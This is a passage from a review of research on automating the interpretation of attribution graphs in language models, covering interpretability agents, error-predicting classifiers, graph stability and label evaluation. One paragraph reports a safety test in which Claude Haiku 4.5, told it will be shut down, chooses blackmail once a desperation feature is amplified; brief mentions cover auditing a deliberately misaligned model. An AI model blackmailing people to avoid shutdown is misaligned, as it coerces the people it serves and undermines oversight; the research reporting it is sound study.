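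Other experiments failed because the code didn't run. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half its code produced errors, often because the model mixed up array dimensions or misused a library. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code but designed weaker tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell between the two on both measures, which may be why it wrote the best descriptions.

If none of an agent's three hypotheses passes a test, HyVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation, so the final account can include a refuted or untested hypothesis. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible so that a person can review them.

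Removing the tests lowered the share of correctly described tasks by 14 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Claude, but by only 3 for GPT-5.4, probably because GPT-5.4 often had no working test to learn from. Removing the observation stage lowered the share by 18 points for Claude and 10 for Gemini, so measuring carefully before guessing matters about as much as testing afterwards.

AI companies have since released more capable models than these four. Newer models probably make fewer coding errors, which would let more of the planned tests run. It is less clear that they would design better tests, because the model with the best plans did not write the most reliable code.

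### A circuit in an ordinary language model

Khan and colleagues also tried three of the agents on Llama-3-8B, which nobody built from a known program. They used a circuit that other researchers had found for adding three numbers. Some of its ten components carry the numbers to the position where the model answers. Others look important but make little difference when one removes them. Three people judged the agents' descriptions:

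| Language model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions of the small networks, yet it got most of these wrong. It often concluded that a component caused the right answer just because the component's output pointed towards it. The test covered a single circuit, so the ranking of the models could easily change on another. But it shows that a good score on small artificial networks may not carry over to real ones.

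Claude's result is encouraging because Claude recognised that some components were redundant, which requires an experiment as well as observation. The three models' training data probably ended before the study of this circuit came out, so they are unlikely to have remembered the answer. Memorisation is a serious concern with better-known circuits, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines it with a similar agent.

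### Telling which feature matters

An agent reading an attribution graph faces the same problem that Gemini had. Several features may seem to be about the right concept, but only some of them affect the answer. In a short note in May 2026, Anthropic showed how hard it is to tell which ones do.

In the note's first example, the model had to give the colour of grass. Two of the active features looked alike, since both responded to text about green and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to be about the codes that web pages use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

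They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, one feature changes the model's answer when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be the right one. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

When Opus saw only the texts that most strongly activate each feature, it scored 0.457 (lower is better), hardly better than guessing. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes improved the score only to 0.446. Human readers and most automatic pipelines rely on these two kinds of information. When Opus saw the texts and a list of the later features that each feature usually drives, it scored 0.381, and with all three kinds of information it scored 0.355.

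The researchers chose these groups because their members look alike, so an agent would probably do better on an ordinary graph. Still, the result is a good reason to let agents look at connections instead of judging each feature by its description, and an even better reason to let them experiment. Opus had to predict the effect of suppressing each feature, but an agent with a steering tool could try all five.

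The researchers found the same pattern in a safety test of Claude Haiku 4.5. In the scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to blackmail the person responsible. Haiku normally refuses. Several features seemed to be about desperation, but only one had connections to later features that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Strengthening that feature led Haiku to choose blackmail, and strengthening the others had no effect.

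### Agents on Neuronpedia and inside laboratories

Neuronpedia's API now lets anyone give a general coding agent the tools to generate graphs, look up features and steer models. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues wrote that building an interpretability tool often takes only "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". They also opened a public directory of interpretability resources where people can submit skills for agents.

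A community project by Zach Goldfine gives coding agents such as Claude Code or Codex a standard procedure for repeating published interpretability studies on other models. The user names a paper and a model, and the agent runs the experiments and submits its results for review. Goldfine used it on six open models to produce a draft replication of an Anthropic study of emotion concepts. The procedure isn't specific to circuit tracing, but agents could use it to check whether an explanation from one model's graphs holds in another.

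Goodfire's agents ran experiments to write the descriptions of individual neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In the companion essay, Cammarata proposes studying whole circuits the same way, with experiments "at agentic scale to test explanations".

In July 2025, Anthropic published a note on agents that audit models, partly with interpretability tools (*Transformer Circuits Thread*). A more recent example doesn't use attribution graphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to turn another model's internal activity directly into text. They gave this tool to agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

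A paragraph describing what the model represents at one point is much easier for an agent to use than a graph with hundreds of nodes, but the graph also shows how one step led to the next. An agent could use such descriptions to find a suspicious moment in a long conversation and then trace a graph for that moment only.

AI labs increasingly need explanations of this kind. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now spends much of its effort finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, including real cyberattacks by AI systems. Such an investigation starts with a question about why a model did something, much like the questions Circuit Oracle takes.

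### Which steps agents can take over

None of these studies gave people and agents the same graphs to explain, so any comparison with human readers is partly a matter of judgement. Software is clearly better at searching, since no person could check 32,000 edges for every new behaviour. Agents are also well suited to looking up features and following edges, because they can read hundreds of descriptions without tiring. It is less certain that they follow the right edges, and the abstract of *Circuit Oracle* offers only indirect evidence of this.

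The best agents also seem about as good as people at proposing what a component does, at least in small circuits. They are less reliable at designing experiments that could disprove their hypotheses and at recognising when a component only appears to matter. Human researchers make these mistakes too. For example, Ameisen and colleagues at first misinterpreted a feature for sums, but they noticed and corrected the error.

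Agents do much better when they have a reliable score to work towards. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce problems such as deception and flattery in a model, with public benchmarks to measure their progress. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. An agent explaining an attribution graph has no such benchmark. It can measure whether steering changed the answer, but several explanations may predict the same change.

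In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes judging explanations by whether they help an expert notice a model's mistakes. In one example, a doctor asks why a system diagnosed iron deficiency and learns that it relied on an assumption about the patient's age group, which the doctor knows is wrong for this patient. Under Barez's plan, an agent would turn the doctor's objection into a hypothesis about the model's internals, find the features responsible, correct the model and check for side effects. This is a research agenda, not a working system, but researchers could already apply the criterion to agents that read graphs. They could show experts a model's right and wrong answers, with and without the agent's explanations, and count how many wrong answers the experts catch.

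## What can thousands of graphs show without anyone reading each one?

Researchers have searched large collections of graphs for a few worth reading, predicted a model's mistakes from measurements of its graphs, and compared graphs to find the features a model regularly uses for a task. A single graph can't provide a general account of how a model does something like addition, and none of this work has produced one yet.

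### From one sum to a rule

A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y for any x and y. Lindsey and colleagues suggest in their joint post that software could merge the graphs of many related prompts to work towards such general rules.

Merging graphs would first require matching features that do the same job. The graph for 57 + 39 might contain a feature for adding numbers that end in 7 and 9, while the graph for 36 + 59 has one for numbers that end in 6 and 9. Software that looked only for identical features would miss this similarity. It would find shared features such as one for the plus sign, but these help little in explaining how the model adds.

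The software would then have to work out how the active features depend on the numbers. There are 100 possible pairs of last digits, so enough graphs might yield a table with 100 entries. This table would be a kind of rule that gives the last digit of any sum. But it would not show whether the model uses a table or a geometric method that the transcoder has broken up into separate features. The merged account would also have to predict which features are active, and what steering does, on sums not used to build it.

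Counting how often features recur across graphs is much easier. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, the features that best predicted a probe's direction appeared 6 to 20 times as often as a random feature, even though the graphs varied from prompt to prompt. One feature appeared in reasoning graphs across 71 prompts and in no memorisation graphs. These counts show which parts a set of computations shares, but not how those parts work together.

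### Searching 1,000 Wikipedia graphs

Patel and colleagues used automatic annotation to search for graphs that might show something unexpected. They took 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, half of them with the preceding sentence for context, and traced how Gemma-2-2B predicted the next word. They kept only sentences where the model's top prediction was correct but had a probability of at most 80 per cent, and excluded predictions of function words, punctuation and word fragments.

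After GPT-5 mini had grouped and named the features, GPT-5.4 rated each graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria:

- a hidden intermediate concept or several steps of reasoning
- several answers or routes in parallel
- concepts more abstract than the words of the prompt
- a mechanism that a knowledgeable person would not expect
- any other interesting structure

Patel and colleagues used these ratings to choose ten graphs, reviewed them by hand and found two interesting.

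One graph was for the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". Many active features concerned rivers and streams, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When the model kept writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the river features reflect planning. But the features may simply promote "Fork", because "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river. Suppressing them after the model has written "Fork" would help show whether they also prepare for "River".

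The other prompt was "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", which the model continued with "Animated". The most likely continuations were all award categories, and the graph had a separate group of features for each, such as animation and documentary, so the model seems to promote several possible answers in parallel. The example is clear, but the way the prompts were selected made such a case more likely, since a model that is unsure of the next word has to give some probability to alternatives.

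Two of the ten graphs reviewed were interesting, but we can't tell how many of the 1,000 were, because the ten were selected using ratings and nobody reviewed the other 990. We also can't tell how much the ratings helped, because Patel and colleagues didn't review ten random graphs for comparison. Without such ratings, Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of their prompts, though on a different model and by a different standard.

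One weakness of the ratings is that GPT-5.4 had to judge whether the groups formed a chain of reasoning mainly from their names. It saw the prompt, the prediction, the groups and descriptions of some influential features, but its instructions include no list of the connections between groups. The instructions also illustrate the criteria with mechanisms that Anthropic had already found, such as the hidden "Texas" step. These examples probably steer the search towards similar mechanisms.

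Still, the search took so little effort that it was a good way to find hypotheses to test, even if most of the selected graphs turn out to be uninteresting. It could not have found the causes of wrong answers, because the selection had removed those answers.

### Predicting errors in reasoning

A classifier can learn from graphs whose features have not been named. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors in a reasoning step can be detected from its graph. They trained per-layer transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each step of a written solution, they used the circuit-tracer library to compute a graph at the step's last token, then pruned it to 80 per cent of the influence.

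They then turned each graph into a list of numbers and trained a standard classifier, which combines many small decision trees, to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. The numbers fall into three families. To see which mattered, Zhao and colleagues removed each family in turn and measured the classifier's score on arithmetic, which was 92.5 with all three:

| Family | Examples | Score without it |
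|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | Number of active features; probability of the top token; uncertainty of the output | 89.6 |
| Nodes | Influence of features and error nodes; average and highest activation; number of features in each layer | 88.3 |
| Connections | Density of edges; presence of hubs; shortest path from prompt to output | 90.9 |

The score, called AUROC, is the percentage chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen incorrect step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100.

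The tasks were to evaluate expressions made of "True" and "False", evaluate arithmetic expressions, and solve the school word problems in the GSM8K benchmark. For both kinds of expression, Zhao and colleagues kept a label only if a larger language model and a program both produced it. For the word problems, they relied on the language model and reviewed many of its labels by hand. They discarded every step after the first mistake, because it is unclear whether a correct calculation with a wrong number should count as correct.

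They compared the classifier with ten other methods. Some use only the model's output probabilities, and others use its internal states, including simple probes. They also trained the classifier on one task and tested it on the others:

| Method | True/False | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method without graphs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| Classifier trained on True/False | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
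| Classifier trained on arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Classifier trained on GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| Classifier trained on all three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

Each classifier clearly beat the methods that don't use graphs on the task it was trained on. On a new task, it usually did worse than the best of those methods, and in two cases it did worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance, so one classifier can learn several patterns of error, though it did not learn a general sign of bad reasoning.

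The classifier would be less useful in practice than its arithmetic score suggests, because only 1.2 per cent of the arithmetic steps were wrong. To catch 95 per cent of the wrong steps, it would also flag 37 per cent of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 steps, it would flag about 114 wrong ones and 3,660 correct ones, so only about 3 per cent of its warnings would be right. To catch as many wrong steps, the best of the other methods would flag 63 per cent of the correct ones.

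Zhao and colleagues also corrected two mistakes by steering. For the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and its most important measurements pointed to an unusually active feature in a late layer, which the researchers traced to a feature associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. In the other case, strengthening a multiplication feature corrected a mistake with a minus sign.

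These two cases show that a person can use the measurements to find a feature that matters. They are weaker evidence that the measurements capture the cause of errors, because suppressing a multiplication feature would probably delay multiplication whether or not the classifier had flagged the step. Zhao and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and say that the method takes far too much computation to be a practical checker.

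### Code and retrieved documents

Two later studies applied the idea to other tasks. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a graph for each line of code that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote in Python, Java and C++. They report that their classifier beat methods based on output probabilities or internal states, and that the signs of error were similar in all three languages. The Java and C++ tasks were translated from the Python ones, so this similarity is less surprising than transfer between different tasks would be. The correctness labels came from GPT-4o.

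In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer questions using retrieved documents, and compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers on each of three benchmarks. Their graphs combine all the features at a token into one node, so the analysis doesn't use the meanings of individual features.

Graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more connections than graphs of incorrect ones, and their influence was less concentrated in a single node. A classifier trained on the graphs was on average 11.5 per cent more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was correct. Such models often assess their own answers poorly, so this baseline is fairly easy to beat.

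Guo and colleagues also used the comparison to improve the model's accuracy. When the documents included irrelevant passages, the words of the question influenced one another more in early layers if the model answered correctly. The researchers therefore strengthened the model's attention within the question, weakened its early attention to the documents, and strengthened the link between question and answer in later layers. Accuracy rose from 56.5 to 61.6 per cent, or about 34 more correct answers out of 667. However, they tested these changes on the same set of questions in which they had found the pattern, and they didn't report whether other changes to attention would have helped as much.

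Telling right answers from wrong ones is easier than sorting the wrong ones by cause. The graphs in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* did not make that sorting possible.

### Comparing the stages of an agent's memory

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* compares graphs to find out which parts of a model do which job. The open-source system mem0 gives an AI agent a memory of facts from earlier conversations. It uses a language model in three separate stages, to extract facts from a conversation (Write), decide whether to add, update, delete or leave stored facts (Manage), and answer questions from retrieved facts (Read). A mistake at any stage can lead to the same fluent wrong answer. In one example, the smallest Qwen-3 model replaced a fact about a user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking.

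The researchers made 200 graphs for each stage in each of six models, or 3,600 in all. They used only cases in which the model had done the stage correctly. For each stage, they counted which features recurred across graphs and kept between 50 and 200 of them. They then switched off the top ten on prompts they had set aside, and compared the effect with that of switching off random active features in the same layers. The table shows the difference between the two effects on the probability of the model's chosen token:

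| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In the smallest model of each family, the recurring features had a clear effect only for Manage. The researchers conclude that small models can decide what to do with a memory before they can reliably extract or use its content. A developer who tested only whether a small model gives valid commands such as "update" could therefore overestimate how well it extracts and uses that content.

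The pattern depends partly on the form of the output. With A-MEM, another memory system, Write already had a sizeable effect in the smallest Qwen-3 model. A-MEM has the model produce keywords and tags instead of free sentences, which may be easier. A model can still do the task when the measured effect is near zero. The smallest Qwen-3 model answered 34 per cent of questions correctly with mem0, so it must use features outside the top ten, attention, or both. In larger models, switching off more than ten features increased the effect for Write, which suggests that their computation is spread over more features.

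A single graph could not have supported this comparison, because it depends on what recurs within a stage and differs between stages. People still had to interpret the recurring features, but that is far less work than reading 3,600 graphs.

The researchers then used the recurring features to identify which stage had caused a wrong answer. They reran only the final Read stage, switching off 30 features associated with each stage in turn. They took the faulty stage to be the one whose features, when switched off, reduced the probability of the answer most. This method identified the right stage for 76.2 per cent of 193 wrong answers by the 8B model. A language model that read the full record of all the stages was right for 73.1 per cent, and a probe trained on labelled failures for 67.4 per cent.

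The lead over the language model is about six answers, which could easily be chance. It is also unclear why switching off Write features during Read should reveal that an earlier, separate Write stage had failed. The method may still be useful, but more as a statistical indicator than as an explanation.

### Is a graph useful if nobody understands it?

The main argument for training classifiers on graphs is that predictions are easier to check than explanations. We can count how often a classifier spots a wrong step, whereas a plausible explanation of the same graph may be false. A classifier also doesn't need good names for features, and it can even learn from error nodes, which people can't interpret, because a large share of unexplained influence may be a warning sign.

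When Zhao and colleagues made the graph just before the model wrote a step, the classifier still scored 86.0 on arithmetic, so it could warn of some mistakes before they appear in the text. But it may partly be recognising hard steps, where mistakes are more likely, rather than detecting errors in the computation. Its advantage over other methods held when the researchers compared expressions of equal length, so length alone doesn't explain the result, but steps in those expressions can still differ in difficulty.

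A more basic objection is that the graph may add little. In the reasoning study, the measurements of connections mattered least. Many of the other measurements, such as activations and the number of features in each layer, require a transcoder but no graph. The graph-learning study by Tan and colleagues offers similar evidence. They trained a network to find known circuits in small artificial models, and its median AUROC on new cases was 94.6 with information passing along the connections and 92.6 without it.

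Labels are another difficulty. To train the classifier on GSM8K, Zhao and colleagues needed a larger language model to mark the steps. Such a model could check new steps directly, with much less computation than making graphs requires, and a simple program can check arithmetic. Graphs would be most valuable where no outside judge can recognise a mistake, but then there are no labels for training, and a classifier trained on easier tasks may not work there.

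So for now, unread graphs seem more useful for deciding what people should read than for replacing a checker. Researchers could test whether the graphs themselves contribute by training the same classifier on the same steps, using only the output probabilities and feature activations, and measuring how much its score falls.

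## How can an automatic reading be checked?

An automatic reading can be wrong in three ways. The graph may misrepresent the model, a label may misrepresent the features it covers, and the explanation may misrepresent the graph. In the Dallas example, the model might not rely on the edge from "Texas" to "say Austin", or the features labelled "Texas" might respond to southern states in general. Even if the edges and labels are right, the reader might call the route through Texas the main one when more of the influence comes through the shortcut from "Dallas".

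A steering test checks all of this at once. If the answer doesn't change as predicted, something is wrong, but the test doesn't show what, so researchers also need a separate check for each part.

### Graphs that change with the settings

The pruning thresholds determine which edges a reader sees, and the default thresholds are arbitrary. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, proposes pruning the same graph many times with different thresholds and giving each edge a stability score:

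stability of an edge = number of settings that keep it / number of settings tried

An edge that survives in every setting belongs to the core. An edge that survives in at least half of the settings, but not all, is "contingent" and may be an alternative path worth reporting. Parekh rejects the rest as noise. With nine settings, an edge that survives in six is contingent, and one that survives in two is noise.

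Parekh combines strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and vice versa. For example, one setting keeps 60 per cent of node influence and 99 per cent of the edge score, and another keeps 90 and 95 per cent. This is necessary because if both thresholds loosened together, every edge in the strictest version would also be in all the others, and the core would just be the strictest version.

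Parekh tested nine such settings on short factual prompts, 50 for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. On average, two versions of the same graph shared about a third of their combined edges. Two people with defensible settings could therefore get quite different graphs. But the nine settings were chosen to differ, so the result doesn't show that a small change in threshold would replace most of a graph.

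Parekh reports that the core is about 40 times smaller than all the versions combined. This ratio matches an analysis whose three settings ran from strict to loose, where 625 of about 25,000 edges appeared in every version. By Parekh's own argument, the core in that analysis is just the strictest version.

The core of the nine-setting graphs kept 81 per cent of the total edge weight for Gemma and 89 per cent for Llama. For Gemma, the core kept more weight than the same number of randomly chosen edges on only 37 of 50 prompts, and on only 20 with five settings. If random edges do this well, the share of weight kept is a poor measure of whether a circuit has the right edges.

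An experiment on 20 prompts gives better evidence. Parekh copied the activations of the core's nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The shift was 19.4 for the core, 6.8 for the same number of random nodes, and 1.6 for nodes with similar influence. Copying all the nodes from the combined versions gave 34.2. The core therefore contains nodes that affect the output, but stability is a weak guide to the importance of individual edges, since its rank correlation with the estimated effect of removing an edge was only 0.29.

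The whole procedure adds about a fifth of a second to computing a graph, so an automatic reader could run it on every graph and leave unstable edges out of its explanation.

Parekh's check can't reveal a bad transcoder because it varies only the pruning thresholds. If a cross-layer transcoder misses a step that the model takes, every pruned version of the graph will miss it too. Detecting this requires a second transcoder. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that two training runs can produce mostly different features, so comparing the two graphs edge by edge wouldn't work. Comparing groups of features would make more sense. If both graphs have a "Texas" group between "Dallas" and "Austin", and suppressing either group has the same effect, the explanation probably doesn't depend on the transcoder.

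Groups are also better than single features for steering. According to *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), switching off a single cross-layer feature usually has no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect when removed alone, because other features have overlapping effects. Checking a graph by removing one node at a time would therefore wrongly dismiss most of it.

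### Testing the method on a known mechanism

Another way to check a graph is to trace a behavior that researchers have already explained by other means. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found MLP neurons that together promote end years later than the start year and suppress earlier ones.

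Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes an attempt to find the same mechanism with a cross-layer transcoder. The researchers made a graph for the 1711 prompt and took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely outputs. They then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different start years and charted how strongly each feature promoted each possible end year.

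They did find features for larger numbers, and many resembled the known neurons, but the match was only partial. The feature with the strongest edge to "18" promoted end years after 12, especially those after 60, almost regardless of the start year. It could promote 62 even when the war had started in 1790. Another feature affected the output only when the start year was 11, much like the lookup features in addition graphs. A third, which ranked 14th of 137 by influence, promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

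The graph also contained a feature that the earlier study had not described. It promoted even end years after odd start years. The texts that activated it most strongly contained contrasts such as "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general.

This is encouraging, because the method found relevant parts without the laborious experiments of the original study. It is weaker evidence that the graph is complete. Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt and picked the clearest ones by hand, whereas Hanna, Liu and Variengien combined results from many prompts. Some of the differences may therefore come from the choice of prompt rather than the transcoder.

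Labels also need a separate check because, for several features in the replication, the example texts and the measured effects disagreed. On this task, the "18" feature mostly promotes large numbers, but someone who read only its example texts would conclude that it picks out the later of two dates.

### Scoring the labels

Researchers usually score a label by giving it to a language model that hasn't seen the feature and testing what the model can predict from it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) defines three common scores:

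| Score | Task for the language model | Result from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the feature's activation on every token, from 1 to 10; the score is the correlation with the real values | 0 |
| Detection | Decide which passages activate the feature | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Decide which marked tokens within a passage activate the feature | 0.5 |

The label "Texas" could pass a detection test if the feature is active only in passages about Texas. The label would do worse on fuzzing if the feature is active on the word "governor" in those passages rather than on "Texas".

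*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared these scores with human judgements. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with the human judgements (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, which explains why they are popular for large sets of features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that choices in the pipeline account for most of the variation in such scores, so comparing scores from different studies is risky.

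The choice of wrong answers can strongly affect a test's result. In the feature detection test by Patel and colleagues, the nine wrong answers were ungrouped features from the same graph. Their pipeline processes every feature and leaves out mainly irrelevant ones, such as those for punctuation, so the right feature should stand out. Human annotators grouped far fewer features, so those they left out probably included many relevant ones. This difference may explain part of the pipeline's large lead over people on this test. Taking the wrong answers from neighbouring groups, such as "Oklahoma" for a "Texas" group, would make the test harder and fairer.

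A more basic problem is that a label can score well without revealing anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters, which can't produce sensible text. They had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions.

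In many settings, trained and random models scored similarly. The gap was wider in small models than in larger ones. Scores fell almost to the level of guessing only in a control that replaced each token's representation with fresh random noise every time the token appeared.

This is probably because a random network still processes the same word the same way each time. A feature can therefore respond reliably to "the" and be correctly described as "the word 'the'". Heap and colleagues found that features from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. They recommend measuring how abstract features are and always including a randomised model for comparison.

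They tested autoencoders, so we don't know how large the effect is for transcoders. But Patel and colleagues had a similar problem with their addition graphs, where the groups scored well but didn't explain how the model adds.

### Choosing a fair control for steering

Researchers steer labelled features to test whether they matter, and they need to compare the result with what happens when they steer other features. If the model stops answering "Denver" after someone suppresses a large group of features labelled "Colorado", the label may be right, or the model may have stopped working properly.

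Birardi and Paulo address this with matched random controls. For each swap of one answer for another, they drew random sets with as many features as the labelled groups and the same number in each layer. They excluded every feature that belonged to a group for a relevant concept. Because size and layers are the same, a difference in the result should come from what the features represent. The table shows how often the original answer disappeared at the default strength:

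| Prompt family | Labelled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| City, state, capital | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| Character, book, author | 64.4% | 88.1% |
| Product, company, founder | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| Painting, painter, first name | 37.8% | 74.4% |

In three of the four families, the random features removed the original answer more often than the labelled ones did. Without this control, a researcher might have taken the 64 per cent for books as good evidence for the labels. Any large enough disruption can remove an answer, and amplifying many features to 20 times their activation is probably large enough. Producing a particular new answer, however, requires features that represent it, and random features at this strength produced the new answer in less than 5 per cent of cases.

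The same reasoning applies to simpler tests. In the capitals experiment by Patel and colleagues, removing the intermediate step made the correct answer less likely, and doubling that step's features made it more likely. Damage alone could explain the first result, but it is a poor explanation for the second.

Random features may also have less influence than labelled ones, so Birardi and Paulo added a control that uses the most influential features, up to the same total influence as the labelled groups. This control produced the new answer for 4 per cent of the state pairs, compared with 73 per cent for the labelled groups at their best. For paintings, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

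Controls can also be flawed, as in an early version of Birardi and Paulo's Dallas experiment. The control used the most influential features, but these kept the labels that the pipeline had given them, and the software used those labels to choose which features to steer. With 200 features, this control succeeded for 82 per cent of states, as often as the labelled groups. Once Birardi and Paulo removed the labels, it succeeded for 2 per cent. A control should have as many attempts as the method it is compared with, so the corrected control is arguably too weak. It had only one combination of features, while the labelled groups could succeed with any of seven.

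### Comparing an agent with human experts

An explanation can be wrong even when the graph is stable and the labels are right. Researchers can compare it with an expert's explanation, but Haklay, Prakash and colleagues found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that a good match can be misleading.

Researchers built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that had already been explained, with 8 to 64 components each. The components were attention heads and MLP layers, not features from an attribution graph. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once.

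The agent studied one component at a time. It could see where an attention head attends, translate the model's intermediate states into likely next tokens, and replace a component's output with its output on another prompt. In each round it analysed the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments. It used about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar functions, and GPT-5 judged which published description best matched each explanation.

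The agent's explanations agreed fairly well with the experts'. Explanations from a much simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one go, also agreed fairly well. Haklay and colleagues give several reasons to distrust the comparison.

**The experts may be wrong or incomplete.** A published study had described one head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent didn't consistently find this. The researchers checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. Scoring the agent against the published description would have penalized it for a reasonable doubt.

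**A correct answer doesn't show how the agent reached it.** The agent often wrote new prompts to test whether a pattern held more generally. For the sentence about Mary and John, it tried companies instead of people and verbs other than "gave". The simpler system could not do this, yet it scored no lower in the comparison.

**The model may remember the published answer.** When the researchers asked Claude about the circuit for names without giving it any data, it listed individual heads and their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the study. Claude's prior knowledge would have been easy to miss, because during the analysis it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly used different terms from the original paper, and still made mistakes in its explanations.

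**The model may guess well.** Claude didn't appear to remember the study of how a model tracks which object is in which box, but it could propose a similar mechanism without running any experiments. Researchers have explained few circuits in detail, and many of these involve the same types of attention head, so few answers are plausible.

To see how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results for the names circuit with shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until shuffled results made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, and then it fell sharply, so Claude must have used the evidence to some extent. It may have stayed accurate with mostly shuffled data because it could still detect the pattern, or because it filled the gaps from memory.

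Khan and colleagues built their benchmark from small networks with known programs, but left out two tasks based on the names circuit because agents might already know the answer.

### Checking groups without an expert

As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) separately from those that determine what it writes (OV), and define the distance between two heads as

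distance = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where each JSD, or Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the output probabilities move after the swap. They then calculate a silhouette score, which compares each head's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means well-separated groups, and a negative score means that heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own. These are the average scores:

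| Task | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent | Simpler system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping and mostly worse than the experts. Results varied a lot between runs, so a researcher could run a system several times and use the score to choose the best result. In four of the five tasks, groups with higher scores also tended to agree more with the experts' groups.

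Even the expert groups scored no more than 0.21, so either heads with the same label are only loosely interchangeable or the measure is noisy. The test also checks only which heads belong together, so a system could group them perfectly and still describe every group wrongly. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

A similar test might work for supernodes. If several features really play the same "Texas" role on a prompt, strengthening one while weakening another should leave the answer roughly unchanged.

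### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

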